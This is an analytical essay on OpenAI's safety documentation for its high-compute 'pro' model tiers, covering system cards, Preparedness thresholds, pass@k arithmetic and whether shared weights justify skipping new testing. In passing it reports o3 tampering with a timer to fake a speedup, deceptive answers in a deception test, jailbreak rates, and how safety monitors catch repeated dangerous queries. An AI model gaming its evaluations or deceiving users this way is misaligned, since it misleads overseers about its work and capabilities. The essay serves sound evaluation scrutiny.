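# Safety documentation for OpenAI's o1-pro, o3-pro and later high-compute model tiers

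## What a system card covers and what a "pro" tier adds to a model

OpenAI sells several of its reasoning models in a standard version and a more expensive "pro" version. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The pro tier runs the same trained network as the standard version but uses more computation on each answer. OpenAI introduced the first pro tier, o1 pro mode, in December 2024, and o3-pro followed in June 2025. Later pro tiers include GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

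OpenAI publishes a system card with most of its major models, reporting the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. It published no separate card for o3-pro and referred readers to the one for o3, saying that both products use the same underlying model (the same network with the same weights). Whether that was reasonable depends on what a card measures and how o3-pro's extra computation affects those measurements.

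### The two halves of a system card

The first half of a system card covers how the model responds to the requests people send, including hostile ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a typical example. For the refusal tests, OpenAI asks the model for material that its policies forbid, such as hateful content or advice on committing crimes. A second language model grades the responses, and the score is the share that do not break the policy. Jailbreak tests put similar requests inside prompts designed to get around a refusal. On the prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model of the GPT-5 release, scored 0.995 and o3 scored 0.985. Hallucination tests count false factual claims. On prompts representative of ChatGPT use, gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate was 65% lower than o3's. In one of the deception tests, OpenAI removed the images from questions about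 images and measured how often the model answered deceptively. o3 did so 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%.

Most of these scores measure how often a single response goes wrong. A user who keeps trying has a different chance of getting an unsafe response, and one of the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for this. It gives an automated attacker n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

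The second half of a card reports dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. The rules for this half come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from April 2025. Severe harm there means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has two levels, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines each in a line:

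- **High** capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm.
- **Critical** capability could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm.

A model at High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In cybersecurity, one way a model can reach Critical is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold.

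OpenAI cannot test for mass casualties directly, so it uses proxy tests with preset scores that it calls indicative thresholds. A score above the threshold is a sign that the model may have reached the level, but not proof. For TroubleshootingBench, one of the biology tests, scientists with PhDs wrote up 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves. They then wrote three questions on each procedure, and each question introduced an error and described the failed result. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set the threshold at their 80th percentile, 36.4%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, scored 48.0%. OpenAI does not rely on any single test to decide the level. The GPT-5.6 series exceeded three of the four biology thresholds for High and none of the three for Critical, and OpenAI treated every model in the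 series as High as a precaution.

Behaviour tests sample what the model does, while capability tests are meant to find the most that a determined adversary could get out of it. For capability tests, OpenAI therefore tries to use versions of the model that rarely refuse, and it works on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. This includes scaffolding, the software around a model that prompts it repeatedly, gives it tools or selects among its outputs. OpenAI still describes the results as a lower bound, since longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more. In the framework, OpenAI says its evaluations are meant to approximate what an adversary could extract, "including by using the highest-capability tier of system settings". On a plain reading, a pro tier is such a setting, though whether a release needs a new assessment depends on other clauses in the framework.

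### Three steps: longer reasoning, parallel attempts, selection

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through the network. Once training has fixed the weights, the main way to put more computation into an answer is to generate more tokens while producing it. This computation is called inference compute, or test-time compute, and there are two basic ways to use it.

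One way to use more compute is to let the model reason for longer. It writes a single chain of steps, and later steps can build on or correct earlier ones. Many OpenAI models have a setting for this called reasoning effort, which OpenAI defines as "the amount of thinking a model uses to work through a problem". A longer chain takes more time because the model writes the steps in sequence, and an early wrong assumption can remain uncorrected to the end.

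The other is parallel test-time compute, in which software gives the same prompt to the same model several times at once. Because the model picks its tokens partly at random, the chains of thought differ, and some may reach a right answer where others fail. The user waits about as long as the slowest attempt takes, but the computing bill grows with the number of attempts.

When a model makes several attempts in parallel, the software has to turn them into one answer. It can take a vote if the answers are short enough to compare exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Voting makes little sense for an essay or a laboratory plan, so a judging model has to read the candidates and choose one. The judging model can also merge several candidates into a new answer, which may be better than any single attempt. Sometimes an outside check is possible, such as running tests on a program.

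Choosing among attempts has a limit, because a selector can only return an answer that the model has already written. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, point out that longer reasoning and repeated sampling both use the same frozen weights and the same prompt, so neither adds new information. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, by then an old Anthropic model, 15 hard programming tasks and let the real test suite pick the best attempt, which amounts to a perfect selector. The pass rate levelled off at 86.7% as the budget grew. It reached 100% when they instead ran the code and fed the error messages back to the model. The experiment is small, and Li and Shi rest their case more on the measurements than on the theory, but the limit on selection follows from logic.

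### What OpenAI has disclosed about the pro tiers

OpenAI's later cards are the most specific about what a pro tier adds. The GPT-5 card describes GPT-5 Pro, under the label gpt-5-thinking-pro, as gpt-5-thinking with a setting "that makes use of parallel test time compute". The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses the same phrase for GPT-5.5 Pro and explicitly states that the underlying model is the same. Both pro products therefore keep the underlying model's weights and use at least some of the extra computation for parallel attempts.

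Neither description covers how many attempts the software makes, whether it votes on, judges or merges them, or whether the model reasons for longer on each attempt than it would in the standard product. Commentators have mostly described the tiers by the size of their compute budget. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi wrote of "vastly larger allocations of compute", which would fit any of these designs.

For o3-pro the evidence is thinner. OpenAI confirmed that it shares its underlying model with o3, but outsiders inferred the rest of the usual account, that software collects several reasoning traces and keeps the best. The GPT-5 card offers some indirect support in a table that pairs each new model with its predecessor, listing o3 Pro as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking-pro. I would not read much into the table alone, because it also pairs GPT-4.1-nano, which is not a reasoning model, with gpt-5-thinking-nano,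 which is. The table shows which product replaces which, and the paired products may work differently.

Even less information is available about o1-pro. OpenAI presented it as o1 with more compute, which could equally mean one very long chain of thought or several shorter ones. Given what came later, parallel sampling is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess for both o1-pro and o3-pro.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

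How much can sampling and selecting add? Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that a perfect selector recognises a correct answer whenever there is one. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the system succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a model that solves the problem 20% of the time and gets 8 attempts, this is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. The same weights, with no further training, go from failing four times in five to succeeding five times in six. The gain depends heavily on the starting point:

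| Success rate of one attempt | Best of 8 | Best of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 11% |
| 5% | 34% | 46% |
| 20% | 83% | 93% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

Problems that the model almost never solves remain mostly unsolved, while those it solves half the time become almost certain to be solved. The success rate rises by the most percentage points on problems between these two levels of difficulty.

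Voting works differently. Take a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote among 5 independent attempts. The vote comes out right if three, four or five attempts are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

So 60% accuracy rises to about 68%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives about 32%, and the vote has made things worse. A vote strengthens whatever answer the model already leans towards. (With many possible answers the condition is milder, since a correct answer that turns up 30% of the time can still win if the wrong ones scatter.)

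The difference between voting and picking also matters for the behaviour half of a card. In a hypothetical example, a model gives harmful help in 5% of its attempts at some request and refuses in the rest. If the software returns the majority result of 5 attempts, the user gets harmful help about 0.1% of the time. If it makes 8 attempts and the selector prefers any substantive answer to a refusal, the user gets harmful help about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95^8). A real selector would probably fall somewhere between these extremes, but the example shows that nobody can tell from "parallel test-time compute" alone whether a pro tier should refuse more or less often than the standard product.

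The real success rate is lower than the 83% above, for two reasons. The first is that the attempts are correlated. They all come from the same network, with the same gaps in its knowledge, so when one fails the others are more likely to fail too. Suppose the 20% is an average over many problems, half of which the model solves 40% of the time and half of which it can never solve. With eight attempts and a perfect selector, it then solves 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^8), or 49%, of the problems. In the extreme case, where the model always solves one problem in five and never solves the other four, the success rate stays at 20% even with eight attempts.

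The selector is the other weak point. Suppose the independent attempts are again correct 20% of the time, and the software uses a judging model that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Because wrong answers are four times as common, the judge accepts 18 correct answers and 16 wrong ones in every 100 attempts. If the software returns one accepted answer at random, 8 attempts yield a success rate of about 51%, and more attempts can't raise it above 53%. In this example the quality of the judge matters far more than the number of attempts, and OpenAI has disclosed less about the judge than about any other part of a pro tier.

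### pass@k, and which tests already cover a pro tier

Evaluators have a standard measure for repeated attempts. pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts; pass@1 is the ordinary single-attempt success rate. It is the score that a perfect selector would achieve. To estimate it, testers usually run each problem n times, with n larger than k, count the successes c, and calculate the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n include at least one success:

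pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

The choice of k can greatly change a result. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI tested several models on simulated network attacks, with 30 runs of each scenario and pass@12 as the main score. ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that can browse and use a computer, solved one scenario once in 30 runs, which gives a pass@1 of about 3% but a pass@12 of 40%. In ChatGPT agent's own system card, OpenAI had run the same scenario 16 times and recorded no successes. The two results are consistent, because a model with a true success rate of one in 30 will fail 16 times in a row more often than not.

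OpenAI used a similar rule for its capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. It ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which leaves some doubt about whether it used the usual formula. Either way, a model gets credit for a challenge if it succeeds at least once in 12 tries.

If a pro tier only samples several attempts of the usual length and selects one, the standard model's pass@12 score already covers most of what the tier can do. A tier that makes 8 attempts cannot be expected to beat pass@12 even with a perfect selector, and its actual selector will be worse than that. A pass@1 score sets no such limit. If the standard model scores 20% on pass@1, the pro tier could score 50% or 80%, and readers could not tell which from the published score.

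Pass@12 results do not cover a pro tier that makes many more than 12 attempts, lets each one reason for longer, or merges partial answers into one that no single attempt contained. OpenAI's descriptions do not rule out any of these. However, some of OpenAI's tests use far more compute than a few parallel attempts. To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI had it search widely used software for flaws in campaigns lasting several days, with many lines of investigation in parallel. A pro setting in ChatGPT seems unlikely to add much to a test like that.

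Single-attempt scores are still common, sometimes for good reasons. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI scored CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, by pass@1 to measure how consistently the model succeeds. An attacker who needs fifty tries is easier to detect than one who needs only one. But a good selector improves consistency, at least where the software can check candidate answers before acting on them.

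The distinction probably matters most in biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, ran its benchmarks on gpt-5-thinking ten times each, and the GPT-5 card gives the averages, for example 41.4% on a test of practical virology. These are still single-attempt scores, because averaging over ten runs narrows the margin of error but gives no credit for the best run. A hacker who retrieves the flag knows that the attempt worked, but a novice with eight conflicting answers about a failed laboratory procedure has no easy way to tell which is right. A pro tier that picks well among answers would help that novice in a way that repeated use of the standard model could not.

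## o1 pro mode, December 2024

OpenAI launched its first pro tier on 5 December 2024, together with the full version of o1. Until then, o1 had been available only as o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Pro mode came with a new subscription, ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*), ten times the price of ChatGPT Plus.

In its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, OpenAI described pro mode as "a version of o1 that uses more compute to think harder". It did not say how much more compute, or how the mode used it. Answers took long enough that ChatGPT showed a progress bar and notified users who had moved on to another conversation. The post contains nothing about safety testing.

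### The advertised gains

OpenAI presented reliability as the mode's main strength. To show it, OpenAI scored three public benchmarks in a stricter way than usual, giving a model credit for a question only if it answered correctly in four attempts out of four. *Higher Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the results for the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students:

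| AIME 2024 | o1 | o1 pro mode |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 78% | 86% |
| Correct on all four attempts | 67% | 80% |

Errors fell by similar proportions on both measures, 36% on the first and 39% on the stricter four-attempt score, although the gains in points were 8 and 13. Pro mode seems simply to have been better at these problems, and the four-attempt score shows much the same improvement.

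The stricter scores also show that o1 solved many questions nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. If it had had a 78% chance on every question, it would have answered all four attempts correctly only 37% of the time (0.78⁴), rather than the actual 67%. In *o1 Turns Pro*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of early reactions, one user reported that pro mode rarely solved anything that o1 could not solve at all, but that things that worked half the time on o1 worked 90% of the time on pro. Three or four independent attempts would be enough for that jump if a correct answer were always chosen when there was one. This fits parallel sampling, though longer reasoning could produce a similar pattern.

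Pro mode scored 79% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to a post by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage that Mowshowitz included in *o1 Turns Pro*. OpenAI reported 75% fewer errors on easier coding competition questions, in a statement that Digital Trends reprinted. None of the advertised results came from a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### o1-pro in the API

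OpenAI added the model to its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) on 19 March 2025, under the name o1-pro. It cost $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens, compared with $15 and $60 for o1 (Crouse, 2025, *Have Some Spare Cash?*). The tenfold price suggests that the extra computation was substantial, though it does not imply ten attempts per answer.

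The API version also supported function calling, which lets a model operate a developer's own software. Pro mode had launched in ChatGPT without even web browsing, so developers could now build kinds of agents that subscribers could not. OpenAI's *o1-pro* page lists a snapshot dated 19 March 2025, but does not identify which checkpoint of o1 (a saved version of the weights) the snapshot runs or mention a system card.

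These figures are now historical, because OpenAI deprecated o1-pro in favour of o3-pro. According to *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model*, o3-pro launched in June 2025 at $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. GPT-5 Pro and its successors have since replaced it.

### The scope of the o1 system card

OpenAI published the o1 system card on launch day, and it does not contain the words "pro mode". OpenAI (2024) wrote in the introduction that the card outlines its safety work on o1 and o1-mini, and later that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models". Exact numbers for the production model, it added, might "vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors.

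It is unclear whether the family included pro mode. OpenAI was selling pro mode as a version of o1, so the phrase could include it. But in the card, OpenAI names only o1, o1-preview and o1-mini as family members. It does not list extra computation among the causes of variation, and a rise from 78% to 86% is more than slight.

OpenAI did not say in the card or the launch post why pro mode had no separate card. The statement about a shared underlying model comes from the o3-pro release six months later. OpenAI may already have reasoned that way in December 2024 without stating it.

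The risk ratings followed the first version of the Preparedness Framework. It had four levels, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated Medium or below with its safeguards in place. OpenAI rated o1 Medium overall, with these levels by area:

| Area | Level | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium | o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat |
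| Persuasion | Medium | Its arguments were about as persuasive as people's, but no better than those of top writers |
| Cybersecurity | Low | It did not add enough to the ability to exploit real-world flaws |
| Model autonomy | Low | It was not capable enough at copying itself out, improving itself or acquiring resources |

o1-preview already had the same levels. For a separate assessment to have blocked pro mode, the extra computation would have had to lift biology or persuasion by one level, or one of the other two areas by two.

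### Which o1 scores already allowed for extra attempts

Some of the tests behind those ratings gave o1 far more than one attempt, and others did not:

| Test | o1's score | How OpenAI counted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 13% | Solved at least once in 12 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | about 24% | At least one bronze medal in 10 |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 59% | Most common answer of 32 |
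| BioLP-Bench (errors in laboratory procedures) | 33–34% | Single attempt |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 40.9% | Single attempt |

The first two scores cover a pro mode that picks one of up to about ten ordinary attempts. The virology score comes from a vote among 32 answers, so a pro mode that voted among fewer answers would probably have scored no higher.

The last two leave more room. Human experts average 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, and a gain of 8 points, as in the AIME, would have put pro mode above them. OpenAI published no pro mode result for laboratory procedures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a gain in mathematics would have carried over to them. Beating the experts on one test would not have settled the rating, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group set the levels by weighing many tests together.

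OpenAI did not present these scores as the highest o1 could reach. In discussing SWE-bench Verified, it said that inference-time compute techniques, among other things, would likely raise o1's score. The same day, it began selling a product built on such a technique.

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for catastrophic risks, got some evidence on selection from an early checkpoint of o1. With simple scaffolding, the model seemed to do worse on METR's multi-step computer tasks than a publicly available model. METR then adapted the scaffolding, partly by adding a choice among six options at each step, and o1 reached the level of people who had two hours per task. Selection was only one of the changes, so its share of the gain is unknown. METR thought about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because o1 had used its tools incorrectly.

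### The tested checkpoint and the released model

Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on several tests in the card. For example, it solved 13% of collegiate-level hacking challenges, while o1-preview solved 25%. When the analyst Dylan Patel pointed this out, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version, which "should be better than the checkpoint we used". Roon also said that the checkpoint in the Preparedness tests followed instructions less well, and that those tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous rather than to show their capabilities.

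Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, discussed this exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He argued that if the tests are meant to certify that a model is safe to release, OpenAI has to run them on the model it releases, not on a weaker version. He also thought some of o1's scores were so low that OpenAI must have failed to elicit the full capabilities of even the earlier checkpoint. He thought pro mode made the problem worse, because he saw no sign that the Preparedness tests had included it. On 11 December he asked OpenAI which results applied to the released o1 or to o1 pro, and by the afternoon of 13 December he had received no substantive reply.

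On 19 December OpenAI added a section on the scope of testing to the web version of the card. In the revised card, OpenAI (2024) reports that it ran the external red teaming (attempts by outside experts to provoke harmful behaviour) and the Preparedness evaluations on "o1-near-final-checkpoint", and the tests of refusals, jailbreaks and hallucinations on "o1-dec5-release". The new section does not mention pro mode.

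So Mowshowitz was right about the dangerous-capability half of the card but wrong about much of the rest. He wrongly assumed that the refusal tests also used an older checkpoint. He guessed that METR worked with the final o1, although OpenAI had stated in the original card that METR had an earlier version. He also read o1's score of 0.72 on StrongReject, a jailbreak benchmark, as a substantial step back from o1-preview's 0.84. In the revised card, o1-preview scores 0.66, so o1 is the more robust of the two.

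OpenAI argued that the older results still applied because the base model had stayed the same. It described the later changes as "incremental post-training improvements", mainly in following formats and instructions. It "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable", but did not say how it determined this. This is a little awkward because OpenAI had attributed o1's lower scores on the hacking challenges largely to o1-preview's better instruction following. The release version followed instructions better than the tested version, so it would presumably have scored higher. OpenAI would probably still have rated it Low in cybersecurity, since it had given o1-preview the same rating with higher scores than the tested o1.

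### Pro mode's distance from the tests

The checkpoint problem also affected pro mode, which already lacked tests of its own. OpenAI did not specify whether pro mode ran on the release of 5 December. Even if it did, it would have differed from the model in the Preparedness evaluations in its later training and extra computation, and the effect of neither was measured. It would have differed from the model in the refusal and hallucination tests only in the extra computation.

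OpenAI launched an improved o1 on 17 December and stated in a footnote to the revised system card that the card's contents did not apply to it. If pro mode moved to the new weights, or if the March 2025 API model used them, that product's documentation described an older model as well as a lower-compute setting. The footnote also makes it hard to read "the full family of o1 models" as covering every later product with o1 in its name.

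Extra computation could also have changed how pro mode responded to jailbreaks. In a jailbreaking contest that OpenAI held with the security company Gray Swan, 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. OpenAI attributed the difference to o1's longer and more detailed answers once an attacker got past its refusals. It advertised pro mode as giving even more comprehensive answers, which might have made successful attacks more harmful. The additional reasoning might instead have helped the model refuse more of them. OpenAI published no measurements of either effect.

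Pro mode was probably not dangerous by the framework's standards. One reason OpenAI gave for its biology rating was that making a biological weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills, which the models could not replace. A slower, more reliable o1 could not have replaced them either. But OpenAI did not make that argument for pro mode in December 2024, which left readers of the card to work it out.

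## o3-pro, June 2025, and the argument that the same model needs no new card

OpenAI released o3-pro on 10 June 2025, and this time gave a reason for not publishing a separate system card. In its release note, OpenAI wrote that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3" and referred readers to the o3 card for "full safety details". The note contains nothing else about safety. Its "Limitations" section lists missing product features, such as image generation.

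o3-pro replaced o1-pro for ChatGPT's Pro and Team subscribers that day, and developers could use it through the API. Unlike o1 pro mode at its launch, it could search the web, run Python code and analyse files. It cost 87% less per token than o1-pro. As *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model* reported, OpenAI also cut the price of o3 by 80% at the same time. That left o3-pro ten times as expensive per token as o3. Without the cut, it would have been twice as expensive.

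OpenAI again disclosed little about how the product worked. Its *o3-pro* page for developers repeats the phrase about using more compute "to think harder" and warns that some requests take several minutes. It also says o3-pro is available only through the Responses API because that interface allows several rounds of model interaction before a reply. This would be consistent with software that calls the model repeatedly for each answer, but using tools also takes several rounds.

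The waiting times are a better clue. In *o3 Turns Pro*, Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of early reactions, one user reported four answers in a row that took between 19 and 26 minutes, and another waited 13 minutes for an answer to a trivial question. Parallel attempts of ordinary length should take little longer than a slow answer from o3, so probably either each attempt ran longer than usual or the software worked in successive stages. Web searches and busy servers may explain part of the delay.

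### The gains over o3

Johnivan (2025), in *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its ‘Most Intelligent Model’*, gives the figures from OpenAI's charts:

| Benchmark | Measure | o1-pro | o3 | o3-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Single attempt | 86% | 90% | 93% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Correct four times out of four | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Single attempt | 79% | 81% | 84% |
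| GPQA Diamond (science) | Correct four times out of four | 74% | 67% | 76% |
| Codeforces (programming) | Single-attempt rating | 1707 | 2517 | 2748 |
| Codeforces (programming) | Four-out-of-four rating | 1423 | 2011 | 2301 |

On a single attempt, o3-pro beat o3 by only 3 points in both mathematics and science. On the stricter measure, it gained 10 points in mathematics and 9 in science. Its mathematics errors fell by 30% on a single attempt and by half on the stricter measure, whereas o1 pro mode had reduced errors by about the same proportion on both. o3-pro's main advantage was consistency, which sampling several answers and choosing among them should produce.

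OpenAI compared o3-pro with o3 at medium reasoning effort. It had run some of the tests in the o3 card at high effort, so the gap between o3-pro and the model in the card may be smaller than it appears in the charts.

Results from outside tests were more mixed. Epoch AI's *o3-pro* page gives o3-pro and o3 the same score, 147, on an index that combines many benchmarks. o3-pro did better at questions about long stories (97% against 89%) and at programming exercises (85% against 81%), and slightly worse at the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (5% against 7%). On LiveBench, another collection of tests, its overall score was no higher than o3's because it did much worse at agentic coding, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI had made it less likely to use tools so that it would not search the web endlessly.

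The extra computation therefore seems to have helped mainly with self-contained questions. OpenAI's biology tests are sets of such questions, while its cybersecurity tests are mostly agentic tasks, so o3-pro was most likely to differ from o3 on the biology tests.

### What the o3 card had measured

OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April, the first card under the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither model reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI ran a final round of automated tests on the launch candidates, so the o3 card did not have the o1 card's problem with old checkpoints.

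OpenAI expected its models to reach High in biology "in the near future". Several tests indicated that they were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. The February card for deep research, a web-research product built on an early version of o3, had already used similar language.

OpenAI used four biology tests:

- **Long questions about making a biological weapon.** These cover five stages, from the idea to the release. A "helpful-only" o3, which OpenAI had trained to answer even unsafe requests, scored above 20% on every stage. The launch version refused all the questions about operational planning.
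- **Virology troubleshooting.** This test has 350 multiple-choice questions. o3 scored above the human average of 40%, but so did the much older GPT-4o.
- **Errors in published laboratory procedures.** The 108 questions ask for a short written answer. Nineteen scientists with PhDs set the comparison, with a median of 42% and a consensus score of 54%. Only the helpful-only o3 with web access beat the median, and no model reached the consensus.
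- **Tacit knowledge.** The questions ask for things that people usually learn only by working in the field. o3 beat the 80th percentile of PhD experts (63%) but not their consensus (80%).

On the last two tests, the best version of o3 scored above a typical or good expert but below a group of experts working together. A small improvement would probably have left it there, but a larger one could have put it above the groups, which no OpenAI model had yet achieved on either test.

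### Where o3's scores could stand in for o3-pro's

As with o1, the way OpenAI counted attempts determines how much a score can say about the pro tier:

| Test | o3's result | How OpenAI counted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 59% | Solved at least once in 12 |
| Simulated network attacks, without help | None solved | Solved at least once in 12 |
| Biology questions | Between the expert baselines on two tests | Not stated, probably single attempts |
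| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71% (helpful-only version) | Single attempt, averaged over 4 |
| PaperBench (replicating AI research papers) | 18% | Single attempt |

Of o3's results, the cybersecurity ones apply best to o3-pro, because OpenAI credited o3 with the best of 12 attempts. The simulated attacks are even stronger evidence that o3's results carry over. OpenAI ran the harder scenario, an intrusion into an online shop, 30 times without help and another 30 with hints, and o3 never completed it. OpenAI also checked how many intermediate steps the models completed without help and found that they "do not get very far". More attempts of the same kind probably would not have changed the result.

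An effect from longer reasoning is harder to rule out. OpenAI attributed o3's gains in the hacking challenges partly to its ability to use long runs, so more computation per run might have improved the results further. However, o3-pro's poor results in agentic coding suggest that it would have done worse than o3 at hacking.

For self-improvement, OpenAI had a good reason to prefer single attempts on SWE-bench Verified. A software engineer doesn't know the hidden tests in advance, so a model shouldn't get credit because one of its many attempts happened to pass them. But o3-pro also returns a single answer, after any internal selection, so its single-attempt score is a fair measure of the product. OpenAI did not publish that score. The omission probably made no difference to the rating, since o3 was so far from replicating research on its own.

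The argument is weakest for biology. OpenAI reported accuracy without saying how many times it asked each question or whether it took a vote among the answers. The card's confidence intervals are for single attempts, so the scores are probably single-attempt averages. These scores leave the most room for improvement by a product that selects better among several answers, and biology is the area where o3 was closest to the High threshold.

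Some of o3's behaviour results may not have applied to o3-pro either. On questions about people, o3 made false claims 33% of the time, twice the rate of o1. The economist Tyler Cowen, one of the users in *o3 Turns Pro*, found that o3-pro hallucinated far less than other models, but a benchmark that measures made-up answers showed very little improvement over o3. OpenAI could have settled the question by rerunning its own test on o3-pro.

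Selection could also have made a fault more common. METR asked o3 to make code run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 instead tampered with the timer, which produced an implausibly good score. If the odds stayed the same and the attempts were independent, there would be an 85% chance that at least one of eight attempts used such a trick, and a selector that relied on the reported speed would choose an attempt that did. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o3-pro's selector could make this mistake.

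### The defence in full

OpenAI published only the first step of an argument, that the two products share a model. A complete version would run roughly like this:

1. The weights of o3-pro are the same as those of o3, so it has no knowledge or goals that o3 lacks.
2. Anyone with access to o3 can already ask it the same question many times and have it choose the best answer. Releasing o3-pro therefore gives an adversary little that is new.
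3. OpenAI judged o3 safe to release to people who might build hostile software around it. If it is safe in their hands, it is safe inside OpenAI's own software.

If all of this is true, o3-pro added no risks beyond those OpenAI had already accepted in April, and a second card would have repeated the first.

The price cut strengthens the argument. OpenAI lowered the price of o3 by 80%, which let everyone buy five times as many attempts for the same money. Few people would demand a new system card for a lower price, yet the cut may have mattered more than o3-pro to an adversary who knows how to use repeated attempts. One user in Mowshowitz's collection, Emad, preferred 20 prompts to o3 over one to o3-pro, except for some very advanced problems. Mowshowitz advised against using o3-pro at scale through the API and recommended running parallel queries in the chat interface instead.

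### Same weights, different results

Outsiders can't check that o3-pro has the same weights as o3, but there is no reason to doubt it. Using the same weights avoids the risks of new training, which can weaken a model's refusals or introduce new behaviors. For example, on 6 June, four days before releasing o3-pro, OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini update intended to improve the length of responses, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

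Sharing the same weights doesn't mean that o3 and o3-pro perform equally well. A dangerous-capability test measures how well a system answers, and OpenAI was selling o3-pro on the grounds that it answered better. On the four-attempt science score, o3 got 67% and o3-pro got 76%.

On 23 May, OpenAI published an addendum to the o3 card for another o3 product, o3 Operator, which operates a web browser for the user. OpenAI had fine-tuned this version, mostly with safety data, so its weights differed from o3's. In the addendum, OpenAI (2025) stated that o3 Operator inherits o3's ratings of below High, but that it had run the biology tests anyway and o3 Operator did worse than o3. The addendum also has new results for refusals, jailbreaks and harmful tasks.

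The two decisions are consistent if new tests are needed only when the weights change, but they look odd from the standpoint of risk. OpenAI checked the biology scores of a product that turned out weaker than o3 and published a sentence about it. Eighteen days later it released a product it advertised as stronger than o3 and did not say whether it had run the same check.

### Sampling o3 at home

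Users could largely have reproduced o3-pro from o3. A short program can send a question to o3 ten times and then prompt o3 to pick the best answer. Someone without scientific training could use such a program, which weakens the objection that a novice cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

The copy would still be imperfect because OpenAI hides o3's raw reasoning. A home-made judge would have only the finished answers to compare, while OpenAI's own selector could compare the complete chains of thought. If o3-pro also reasons for longer on each attempt, as the waiting times suggest, generating more ordinary o3 answers would not make up for that.

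Repeated requests are also easier to notice than a single one. OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that it was developing better ways to identify dangerous biological prompts and act against the accounts behind them. It also relied on human monitoring to catch people who keep changing their approach after a block. Someone who asks o3 the same dangerous question twenty times gives these systems twenty chances to notice, but needs to ask o3-pro only once.

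How much this matters depends on the monitor that reads the answers. OpenAI tested one such monitor on 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe, and it missed four. If OpenAI ran the same monitor on o3-pro, it would presumably have blocked most dangerous answers, however much computation o3-pro used. OpenAI did not make this argument in the release note, although it would have been one of the better ones for its decision.

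### How hostile was the scaffolding in the tests?

The last step of the defence depends on evidence that OpenAI had tested o3 inside software at least as effective as o3-pro's. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had tried custom training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant". It did not say which tests used which scaffolding, or whether any biology test combined many attempts with a judge.

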